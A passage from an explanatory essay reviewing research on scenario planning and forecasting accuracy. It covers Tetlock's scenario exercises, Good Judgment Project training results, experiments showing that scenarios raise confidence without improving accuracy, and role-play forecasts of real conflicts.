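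Experts also tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome when they are asked about it alone. In 1995 Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a hospital patient to doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes: the patient would die in hospital, go home but die within a year, live one to ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164 per cent.

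*Support Theory* also found that people's probabilities add up to 100 per cent when there are only two possibilities. Someone who gives a strike a 30 per cent chance will give no strike about 70 per cent. The probabilities stop adding up correctly when there are three or more possibilities, as there are in most scenario sets. The error was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, much as counting cases reduced errors in the Linda problem.

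### Foxes, hedgehogs and the break-up of Canada

The best-known test of unpacking with real forecasters is in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants had been telling companies that scenarios would cure overconfidence by making managers imagine how they could be wrong, and Tetlock tried scenario exercises on his political experts.

Tetlock had already found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their experience did. He borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and tolerate contradictions. Foxes were better calibrated, and better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They also learned more from mistakes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when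 events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. It seemed reasonable to hope that imagining more futures would make hedgehogs think more like foxes.

One exercise was about Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1.0, as they should. They then went through a tree of more specific futures and gave a probability to each. These futures combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different degrees of bad feeling between the two sides. Their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

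*Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports that the people most prone to the error were foxes who specialised in the topic. Collins gives the 2.09 for foxes without mentioning their specialism, so it isn't clear whether the figure describes all of the foxes or only the Canada specialists. Either way, knowing more did not prevent the error. Someone who knows a lot about Canada can see how Quebec's departure might lead Alberta to drift towards the United States and the Maritime provinces to cling to Ontario, and each future seems quite believable while she is thinking about it.

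In a second exercise, on the Japanese economy, the experts again raised their probability estimates for almost everything they imagined. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the effect was stronger for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

Tetlock then told the experts that their probabilities were impossible. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers. Foxes stayed closer to the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise and scaled them down, like the forecaster who ended up at 0.33. According to Collins, this lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

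Foxes, who draw on many ideas, are good at forecasting partly because they change their minds when they learn something. They also seem to change their minds when they have only imagined something. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, did better in the scenario exercise because they dismissed the odd stories and so had nothing to correct. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes and failed to open the hedgehogs' minds. Most people who enjoy scenario workshops are probably foxes, so the exercise may attract the people it harms most.

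There is strong evidence that the experts' probabilities became incoherent, because a total of 1.58 is wrong whatever happens to Canada. The evidence that their forecasts became less accurate is much weaker, and LeCompte calls it "limited". It depends on what happened to one country and one economy. Canada has not broken up, so a forecaster who moved from 0.2 to 0.33 on a break-up got a worse Brier score, 0.11 instead of 0.04. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by only 50.6 to 49.4 per cent in the referendum of October 1995, and a few tens of thousands of them could have changed the result. A Yes vote would have led to negotiations rather than an immediate break-up, but if Canada had eventually split, 0.33 would have been the better forecast, and the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs might have come out differently.

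Tetlock's exercise also differed from ordinary scenario planning in that his experts had to assign a probability to every branch, while most planning teams write only a handful of stories. Members of those teams presumably still find the imagined futures more likely afterwards, but without numbers nobody can see that their probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent.

### Causes that nobody misses

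Imagining less can also lead to poor estimates, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Theirs listed reasons why a car might not start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged under each heading.

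Some participants saw a shorter tree of reasons a car might not start, which left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have counted those causes under "all other problems". Based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree, they should have assigned about 47 per cent to that heading, but they assigned only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics certainly knew that the ignition could be at fault, yet they assigned 22 per cent instead of 44.

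Some of these participants may have reclassified the missing causes instead of forgetting them. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that the headings were loose enough to allow this. A person who doesn't see "starting system" on the list might reasonably count a faulty starter under the battery. That would account for part of the gap, but vandalism is harder to count under a heading such as the fuel system.

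Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a cause a larger share when it was split into two headings. Support theory explains both results, since people think of evidence for what is on the list and very little for what is left off. Forecasters who use a short list give too little probability to everything outside it, and those who use a long list can easily give too much to whatever it covers in most detail.

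Suppose the retailer asks its forecaster how likely the port is to close for a week next year. She considers a strike, a storm and "anything else", and gives "anything else" 2 per cent. A colleague then reminds her about fires, sunken ships, terminal software failures and customs disputes. She gives each of these 3 per cent, which raises "anything else" to 12 per cent. Her first estimate was probably too low because she had forgotten causes such as sunken ships, but her second may be too high because she has now pictured each disaster. She can't work out which is wrong by thinking for longer, so she needs to find out how often ports like this one have closed for reasons other than strikes and storms. If that happened in four of the last hundred years of port operation she can find, about 4 per cent is a good starting point.

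### Remedies

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had students evaluate research on the death penalty. Telling them to be as objective as possible did little to reduce their bias. It worked much better to ask them whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had pointed the other way.

In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman asked participants to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judge how likely the outcomes were. Those who explained two were less biased towards the outcome they had explained first. Any plausible second outcome had this effect, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to consider further possibilities too. Implausible alternatives had little effect. For example, if a planning team has written a scenario about a strike, adding one about an asteroid impact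 would do little to make the team less sure of the strike.

Listing more alternatives doesn't always help. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked students to list ways a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. Students who had to list ten found it difficult and judged the real result *more* inevitable. Listing two had no such effect. Like the students who couldn't imagine an inflamed liver, those asked for ten seem to have drawn a conclusion from the difficulty, in this case that there weren't many alternatives.

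Tetlock's experts considered many alternatives and their judgments got worse, which seems hard to reconcile with Hirt and Markman's result. The likely reason is that Hirt and Markman's participants explained each outcome once, while Tetlock's tree divided the ways Canada might change much more finely than the ways it might not. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it fits LeCompte's point about change and the arithmetic of the imaginary break-up, where unpacking both outcomes left the forecaster's estimate at 0.2.

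Quiet years are dull to write about, so the retailer's team will be tempted to write three disasters and one paragraph in which nothing happens. If the stories are for forecasting, the team should work out the quiet year in as much detail as the strike, including why the union might settle, what the employer could offer instead of cranes, and who would lose money if the port closed and put pressure on both sides.

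Tetlock also found that the technique could partly correct hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected whatever happened. When his experts reviewed the conditions at the time of their forecasts, they remembered those forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly. Inventing alternative histories was less successful. According to LeCompte, the probabilities again added up to well over 100 per cent, and foxes again did worst.

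A forecaster can at least check that her probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a large forecasting tournament, later taught its forecasters to do this. If the total is 120 per cent, she knows that something is wrong, but not which estimates are wrong. Dividing them all by 1.2 assumes that each is too high by the same proportion, and there is no reason to believe that.

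Suppose an analyst gave a strike a 30 per cent chance before writing five stories in which it happens, and now it feels more like 45. She would do better to go back to her first estimate and ask what she has learned since. She should raise it if she discovered while writing that the union has built up a strike fund, but stay at 30 if she has learned nothing new.

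## Experiments on forecasts and decisions

An analyst whose estimate rises from 30 to 45 per cent while she writes a scenario can't tell by introspection whether she has become more accurate. Researchers can test whether scenarios improve accuracy by teaching some forecasters to use them, but not others, and scoring both groups against what happens. The Good Judgment Project ran the strongest such experiment in 2011 and 2012, during a forecasting tournament it had entered.

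### Forty-five minutes of training

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project tested its own methods in the first year. The project randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. It also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25.

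The scenario training taught people to think up new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees. The probability training taught them to start from base rates, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

People with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with none (t(1056) = 3.25, p about 0.001), and people with probability training did better still (t(1053) = 2.23, p = 0.026). The second result is less secure than the first, because a gap at least that large would appear about 2.6% of the time even if the two kinds of training were equally good.

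The project used the doubled version of the Brier score, on which saying 50 per cent to everything earns 0.50. These are the averages for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Arrangement | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
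| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training made the most difference in a question's first week, when it lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.06. It made almost no difference in the middle weeks, and in the last week the scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Probability training helped throughout. Perhaps imagining how a question might turn out is most useful before there is any news about it. But each group had fewer than 200 people on average, and a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

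The experiment also didn't test story-writing by itself. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the scenario training first taught people to make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up correctly. They then questioned their assumptions, looked for the main causes, and used a best and a worst case to set a range that should contain the answer 95 per cent of the time. The training also warned them against predicting too much change. Tetlock helped to run this experiment, and the experts in his earlier work had given probabilities that didn't add up and predicted too much change when they worked through possible futures for Canada. So the training may have worked because it taught people to add up probabilities and to be cautious about predicting change. The control group had no lesson, so any 45-minute lesson might also have helped by making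 people take forecasting more seriously.

Chang and colleagues reanalysed the first year and found that the two kinds of training worked about equally well. Scenario training improved the average score by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent, from 0.42 to 0.38 in both cases. On the scale used earlier, that is a change from 0.21 to 0.19, roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 70 per cent and one who always says 75 per cent.

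This analysis covered 384 people who had each attempted more than 30 questions. They included 152 untrained forecasters and 113 with scenario training. If the groups started at about the same size, excluding less active people removed more forecasters with scenario training than untrained ones, and the scenario-trained forecasters who remained may have been unusually keen. The first paper's comparison, with about 1,590 people, is less prone to this problem.

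The project stopped testing scenario training separately after the first year. Mellers and colleagues randomly moved the people who had received it into the untrained group or the probability group. According to Chang and colleagues, the second year's training combined material from both lessons and improved scores by 12 per cent. The training changed again for the third and fourth years, when it improved scores by 6 and 7 per cent. By then the part closest to scenario writing was a reminder to consider "wildcards, accidents, and black swans".

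In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. Forecasts they attributed to comparison with similar past cases had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.40 for those attributed to wildcards and 0.37 for those with no box ticked. People may have thought of wildcards mainly on difficult questions, so the scores don't show that the reminder to consider them was useless. They do suggest that much of the training's benefit came from using base rates.

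### More confidence without more accuracy

Companies often give their forecasters a sales graph together with a few scenarios. In 1987 Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol tested the effect of adding scenarios on 82 business students. Some saw only a graph of past sales, and others also read an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. The scenarios made students more confident in their forecasts, but not more accurate or less surprised by the results, according to Gökmen's review of such experiments (*Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, doctoral thesis, University of Strathclyde, 2022). The students seemed to pick one scenario and ignore the others.

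In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students at Bilkent University 20-week sales graphs for six phones and tablets. For each product, the students forecast sales in week 21, said how sure they were, and decided how many units to make, with a limit of 750 units in total. One group saw only the graphs. A second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. In one pair, the optimistic scenario described how a popular phone might sell even better as the economy changed, and the pessimistic one described how a dispute with a supplier might interrupt production.

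The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random variation to an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students with no scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. Ordinary forecasting software missed by 10.7.

People who forecast from a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point. In this experiment, scenarios made this worse. If sales had just gone up, students seemed to believe the optimistic story and disregard the pessimistic one, and if sales had just fallen, they did the reverse. Students should not have raised their forecasts at all when the last week's sales were above average. For the less variable products, students without scenarios raised theirs by about 1.1 units for every unit above the average, and students with scenarios raised theirs by about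 1.5.

Students who received scenarios also made worse production decisions. On average, the students' plans would have sold 665 units without scenarios, 628 with mild ones and 643 with strong ones. Making 125 units of each product would have sold 696. Most students in every group left some of the 750 units unused, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they did so. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and adjusted every plan to use all 750 units, the groups' results no longer differed significantly. The scenarios therefore seem to have worsened the decisions by worsening the forecasts.

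Yet the students liked the scenarios. They rated them between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts.

This is a slightly unfair test of scenarios. Because the sales were random, the story about the supplier couldn't contain any information about week 21, though in a real company it might. The experiment shows that people have trouble setting aside an uninformative story and can't tell that it was unhelpful, but it doesn't show what they would do with a true warning.

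The scenarios did not make the students detectably less overconfident, although supporters often say that seeing several futures has this effect. In 402 of 408 forecasts, the students' stated confidence implied that sales varied less than they really did. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a similar study of phone sales in which people who read optimistic scenarios changed a computer's forecasts more and felt surer of the result. It also reports that reading an opposing scenario afterwards made people *more* confident in their first forecast. Hirt and Markman, by contrast, had found that explaining a second outcome weakens the influence of the first. The results may differ because Hirt and Markman's participants had to construct the explanation, while these forecasters could read the opposing scenario and find reasons to dismiss it.

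In a 1996 experiment, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek also used ready-made scenarios. They asked 186 psychology students to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago, and gave them scenarios in which the quantity rose, fell or did some of both. Students who saw several scenarios were no less confident than those who saw one.

Paul Schoemaker got a more encouraging result in 1993, when he had people write the scenarios themselves. He asked each person for a range that they were fairly sure would contain the true value of an uncertain quantity. People usually make such ranges too narrow. In the first experiment, with 65 MBA students at the University of Chicago and 63 of their friends, writing several scenarios made the ranges wider. But in a second experiment, with 75 students, extreme scenarios sometimes made the ranges narrower. For example, someone who writes an absurd account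 of a year-long strike may conclude that nothing like it could happen, and become more confident that a strike would be short.

Schoemaker's last experiment raised a doubt about what the wider ranges were worth. He asked 109 students how strongly various trends and uncertainties went together, and most gave answers that couldn't all be true. Suppose the retailer's analyst thinks that new cranes and strikes have a correlation of 0.9, and that strikes and lost shipping lines do too. (A correlation of 1 means that two things always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no such connection.) The cranes and the lost lines must then have a correlation of at least 0.62:

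0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

If she puts it at 0.2, she has contradicted herself, although each number looks reasonable on its own. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios might reduce overconfidence, but by relying on inconsistent beliefs. Widening a range helps if it was too narrow, but it doesn't tell the analyst where the middle should be.

### Easy stories and difficult ones

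Experiments on optimism make the difference between reading a scenario and writing one a little clearer.

Lisa Sedor (2002) gave 86 financial analysts information about a company, written as either a scenario or a list, and asked them to forecast its earnings. Those who read the scenario made more optimistic forecasts for the second year (p = 0.02, one-tailed test). The effect on first-year forecasts was weaker and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.09). A follow-up with 49 MBA students suggested that the form was responsible rather than any difference in content. Because the analysts were doing roughly what they do at work, their results are a better guide to real forecasts than most of the student experiments.

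Kyeong Sam Min and Hal Arkes (2012) had people write scenarios for their own plans. Their first experiment began with 185 engaged people. Those who had to write a five-step plan made more realistic predictions than those who had to write a two-step plan. In a second experiment, with business students, an optimistic scenario in eight steps also produced less over-optimism than one in two steps, but for pessimistic scenarios the short version reduced optimism more.

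A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, but extra detail reduced optimism here. The reason seems to be the effort of writing it. People conclude that things may go wrong when they struggle to describe how everything goes right, or when they can easily describe how things go wrong. A third experiment supported this explanation by changing how people interpreted the feeling of ease. The longer optimistic scenario reduced over-optimism when they thought of ease as a good sign.

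If so, these people corrected their forecasts without necessarily learning anything about their plans. The correction helped because people are usually too optimistic, and it might do harm where they are too pessimistic. It might also fail for a practised writer who finds it easy to write eight steps. Someone who asks a language model to write the steps avoids the difficulty, though Min and Arkes didn't test that.

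Eighty of the 185 engaged people dropped out before the follow-up survey. Gökmen says the researchers corrected for this, but losing so many makes the first experiment less convincing than the later ones, which kept more of their participants.

### Which option people choose

A scenario can change a decision without changing anyone's forecast. The retailer's directors might still think a strike has a 30 per cent chance, but realise how much more it would cost them if they had already sold the warehouse.

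*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops in which experts judged several long-term investments, worked with one or more scenarios, and judged the investments again. The workshops were part of an American infrastructure project, and the experts came from freight companies, government, universities and community groups. Gökmen's summary covers two of the three experiments, with 342 and 275 participants. About 55 per cent changed their judgement in the first and about 70 per cent in the second, but average confidence hardly changed in either (p = 0.13 and p = 0.98).

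Experts who found an investment useful in the scenario tended to become more favourable to it, and those who found it wasteful became less so. This is partly reassuring, because they were evidently thinking about the investment and the future together. But it also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the scenario. The retailer's directors will probably keep the warehouse if they read only the strike story, and may well sell it if they read only the recession story, even though neither story indicates how likely a strike or a recession is.

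Nobody judged the investments a second time without a scenario, so some people may have changed their judgements just because they were asked twice. But that wouldn't explain why people switched in the direction that fitted the scenario. The experiments also can't show whether the new judgements were better, since no one knows yet which investments will pay off.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, which researchers can detect without waiting to see how a decision turns out. A person shows this bias if she changes her choice when someone describes the same results differently. For example, she might approve a plan that saves 80 per cent of the autumn stock but reject one that loses 20 per cent. Meissner and Wulf had 252 graduate students use a full scenario process, part of one, or ordinary strategy tools such as a list of strengths and weaknesses. Different students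 took the tests before and after, so nobody could improve through practice.

The full scenario process reduced framing bias, and students who used it rated the quality of their decisions higher on a questionnaire than students who used the ordinary tools. But the ordinary tools also reduced the bias, so much of the benefit may come from working through a decision in an organised way, whatever the method. The questionnaire also didn't measure whether the decisions would have turned out well.

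Managers often keep a strategy that used to work after conditions have changed. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) studied this problem with a game, which has the advantage that players actually win or lose. Players had to change their strategies over several rounds to succeed, and analysing multiple scenarios helped. The result fits the idea that scenarios prepare people to abandon a plan. But because changing was always correct in this game, anything that made players more willing to change would look like good judgement. The retailer also needs to know when to keep its plan. A second version of the game, in which the original strategy remained best, would show whether scenarios help people recognise when conditions have changed or just encourage them to change strategy.

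### What most studies measure

Most research on scenario planning is less rigorous than these experiments. Gökmen's review covers 21 studies, and the most common method was a questionnaire before and after a workshop. Participants generally reported small to medium improvements, for example in how well they thought about complicated systems. Many also said they felt listened to, met useful people or changed how they worked. These results don't show that forecasts or decisions improved, though the reported benefits may be good reasons to hold a workshop.

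People can also be wrong about what they have learned, as the students who liked the misleading scenarios were. Christopher Zegras and Lisa Rayle (2012) ran workshops with 37 people, 17 of whom answered the questions both before and after. The participants said they understood the problem better, but their answers showed no significant improvement in shared understanding.

Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate a workshop's effects from those of other changes at the company, such as job cuts or new leaders, which could also affect how staff answer questions. Workshops also bring people together to talk, which may help even without scenarios. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, untrained people scored 0.31 in a question's last week when working alone and 0.22 when working in teams (lower is better). That gap is larger than any improvement from scenario training in the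 same table. A fair test would compare a scenario workshop with an equally long discussion of the same decision.

Even studies with a comparison group can be hard to interpret. Thomas Chermack and colleagues (2017) measured resilience before and after scenario planning. It changed significantly among the 48 people who took part (p = 0.02) and a little less clearly among the 44 who didn't (p = 0.07). Without a direct comparison of the two changes, these results don't show that scenario planning made the difference. If both groups became more resilient, the scenarios may have added very little.

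The 21 studies may not be fully independent either. Three compare 48 people who did scenario planning with 44 who didn't, and measure creativity at work, resilience and grief over changes in the organisation. (Grief rose after the workshops, which the researchers hadn't expected.) Three others each studied about 130 people from ten organisations, without a comparison group. Some of these studies probably gave different questionnaires to the same people. Counting every publication as a separate success would then overstate how often researchers have tested the method.

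Gökmen also reports that people sometimes partly or completely rejected scenarios that others had written for them. He recommends that people write their own, and Schoemaker's first experiment gives that advice some support. But the evidence for rejection comes from two studies, Kuhn and Sniezek's and the one on infrastructure investments, which differ in many other ways. A better experiment would have half the participants read a scenario and the other half write one about the same question.

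Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the quality of the research. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most of the literature explains how to plan with scenarios and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence about the features it recommends. The European Environment Agency examined 52 pieces of research and reported a shortage of work on scenario planning's influence. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the researchers behind the infrastructure workshops, called evidence about scenario planning's effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent" and said that the few experiments contradicted one another.

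Some of the contradictions are easier to understand if accuracy, confidence and choice are treated as separate outcomes, since a change in one does not necessarily accompany a change in another. The infrastructure experts changed their choices although their average confidence stayed the same, and Schnaars and Topol's students became more confident but no more accurate.

Nearly all of this research also covers much shorter periods than scenario planners usually consider. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The infrastructure experts gave their second judgements straight after using the scenarios. One study followed a Scotch whisky company for two years and found that its managers had begun to question old assumptions, but it had no comparison company. The experiments therefore offer some evidence about forecasting next year's strike,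 but almost none about whether scenarios for 2040 would help the retailer decide what to build now.

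## Acting out a scenario

When the retailer's analyst wrote her strike story, she decided what the union, the employer and the shipping lines would do. A planning team can instead give those decisions to other people in a tabletop exercise, where participants play the actors and choose what each one does. Soldiers call this a wargame, especially when the players oppose one another. Emergency services use similar exercises to rehearse for disasters.

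### How an exercise runs

To act out the port dispute, the retailer might recruit five people to play the union's leader, the employer, a shipping manager, the harbour master up the coast and the retailer's own head of supply. They all read the same account of the dispute up to June, and each gets a private sheet of aims. For example, the union's leader faces an election in October, and the employer will lose a large deposit if he postpones the cranes.

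Each turn covers a month. The players bargain, in the room or in the corridor, then write down what they will do. An umpire uses judgement, fixed rules or dice to decide the results, such as how many diverted ships the smaller harbour can handle. After the last turn, the players reveal their private aims and explain their choices. The retailer might learn in this review that the shipping manager left in July, before any strike, because nobody had told him how the talks were going.

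The analyst would probably never have written that, because her plot depended on the ships arriving in August. The players don't know the plot and have no reason to stick to it.

A single run can't show how likely an outcome is, though. If it ends in a strike, the retailer knows only that these five people, with these aims and this umpire, could reach one. Even if three of ten runs ended in strikes, the true rate among groups like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. More runs would narrow that range, but volunteers in a meeting room may still strike more or less readily than real dockworkers. Researchers can test whether role-play predicts real outcomes by acting out conflicts that have already ended, with players who don't know the result.

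### Students, game theorists and eight real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting decisions in six real disputes: role-play, the unaided judgement of people who only read about the dispute, and the predictions of experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Everyone picked the decision they thought most likely from the same short list.

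One dispute was between nurses and hospital management over pay. In each group, two players acted as managers, two as union representatives and one as a mediator. They read their roles before they read about the conflict, and they wore name badges. If the two sides hadn't agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. In 18 of the 22 groups, the players reached the same decision as the real parties. Most players were students. Two groups contained people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither had finished after an hour and a half, but both then correctly guessed the real settlement.

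Across the six disputes, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, of which 64 per cent were correct on average. Twenty-one game theorists got 37 per cent right, and people using unaided judgement got 28 per cent, about the same as guessing. Some of the role-play and unaided forecasts came from earlier studies by J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues.

The game theorists beat the role-players only on a dispute about a drug called Panalba. Everyone in that role-play acted as a member of the drug company's board, and nobody represented the consumers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded the dispute because the two sides never met, which lowered the game theorists' score to 28 per cent and the role-players' to 61 per cent. His reason is sensible, and he had already argued that role-play suits conflicts in which the parties interact, but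 he excluded the dispute after seeing the results.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three disputes to the remaining five. These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists want government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
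| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
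| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people expect this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to guess how well each method would do. The median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play by novices.

A single role-play was still wrong 38 per cent of the time. Green got better results by taking the most common outcome of the role-plays for each conflict, which was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The role-play method was wrong about the artists' protest, in which the government gave in completely. Only 4 of 14 groups reached that decision, although almost all the others came close to it.

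The share of runs that end a certain way might also serve as a rough probability of that outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which unaided judges put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, while the estimate from role-play was 42 per cent. The parties did cancel it, so role-play had the better Brier score (0.34, against 0.77 for the judges), but this is only one case.

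### Playing a role and thinking about one

Scenario writers already try to see events from each actor's side, as the AI Futures Project advises. *Role Thinking*, the follow-up Green and Armstrong published in 2011, suggests this isn't enough. They asked people to think about how each party would see a conflict before predicting the decision. Across nine conflicts, 27 postgraduates at a naval school were right 31 per cent of the time and 103 second-year students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

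One possible explanation is that a role changes how people read the facts. Green describes a 1995 experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues asked people to estimate a fair judgement in a legal dispute. People who knew which side they would represent before they read the evidence gave estimates that favoured that side. This bias is a fault in a judge, but it makes a player more like the person she is playing, who is also biased. An author who thinks about each side in turn may be too fair to both.

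The interaction probably matters too. In a role-play, the union's leader responds to an actual offer, perhaps a rude one, and the employer responds to her response. Someone thinking alone has to guess every step. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that collaboration didn't seem to make forecasts more accurate, which suggests that role-playing groups don't do better simply because several people discuss the problem.

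Experts can improve their forecasts without acting anything out. In the same thesis, experts who followed a set procedure for comparing a dispute with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time, roughly halfway between the accuracy of unaided judgement and that of role-play.

### Objections to the experiments

The main objection is that game theorists might do better on other kinds of dispute, as commentators on the 2002 results suggested. Green therefore chose the three new cases to match the kinds of conflict that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. The theorists averaged 39 per cent on the new cases, up from 26 per cent on the old ones, but the role-players averaged 63 per cent.

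Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' forecasts on all eight conflicts. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 attempts. But eight is a small sample, and Green accepts that he may have favoured a certain kind of conflict by choosing ones with plenty of available information.

Researchers also compiled six of the eight lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended. Someone who knows the result may unintentionally hint at it in the description, and will certainly include it among the choices. The retailer has to write its list for the port without knowing the result, so the list might leave out what the union eventually does.

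Deciding which answer was correct also took some judgement. Green asked five people to rate how useful each possible answer would have been as a forecast. In three of the conflicts, most of them thought no answer fully matched what had happened. Scoring the forecasts by usefulness still gave the same ranking, with role-play forecasts averaging 6.6 out of 10, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

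The game theorists may not have used much game theory. In the 2002 study, five economics students read the experts' explanations and rated them, on average, 2.2 out of 10 for evidence that they had applied it. One economist, Herbert Gintis, told Green that predicting individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a commentary by George Wright, reports Gary Bolton's argument that people need game theory to design a role-play. These are good reasons not to judge game theory by the results, but they matter less to a scenario writer, who mostly needs to know whether acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking about it.

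A more serious problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from two people who favour role-play. Armstrong had collected much of the early data. He also expected the reviewers to reject such an unwelcome result, so he told Green that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green answered any substantive criticism reasonably. Both men asked for game theorists to repeat the work, Green in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), his reply to the commentators. Until someone independent repeats it, the doubled accuracy is promising but not established.

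The retailer could try role-playing cheaply. Green estimates that describing a conflict properly takes about 40 hours, and that ten role-plays with six students each cost about as much as ten more hours of an expert's time. In the chapter *Role playing* (2001), Armstrong recommends the method mainly for conflicts between two parties who are responding to a large change, which fits the case of the dockworkers and the cranes fairly well. Role-playing would be much less useful for forecasting how fast trade will grow.

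The people who run an exercise may also dismiss its results. In 1999, when New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, played the managers of the new firms. The executives ignored the players' behaviour because it was so unlike what they thought sensible. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and that the company was worse off for ignoring it.

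### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

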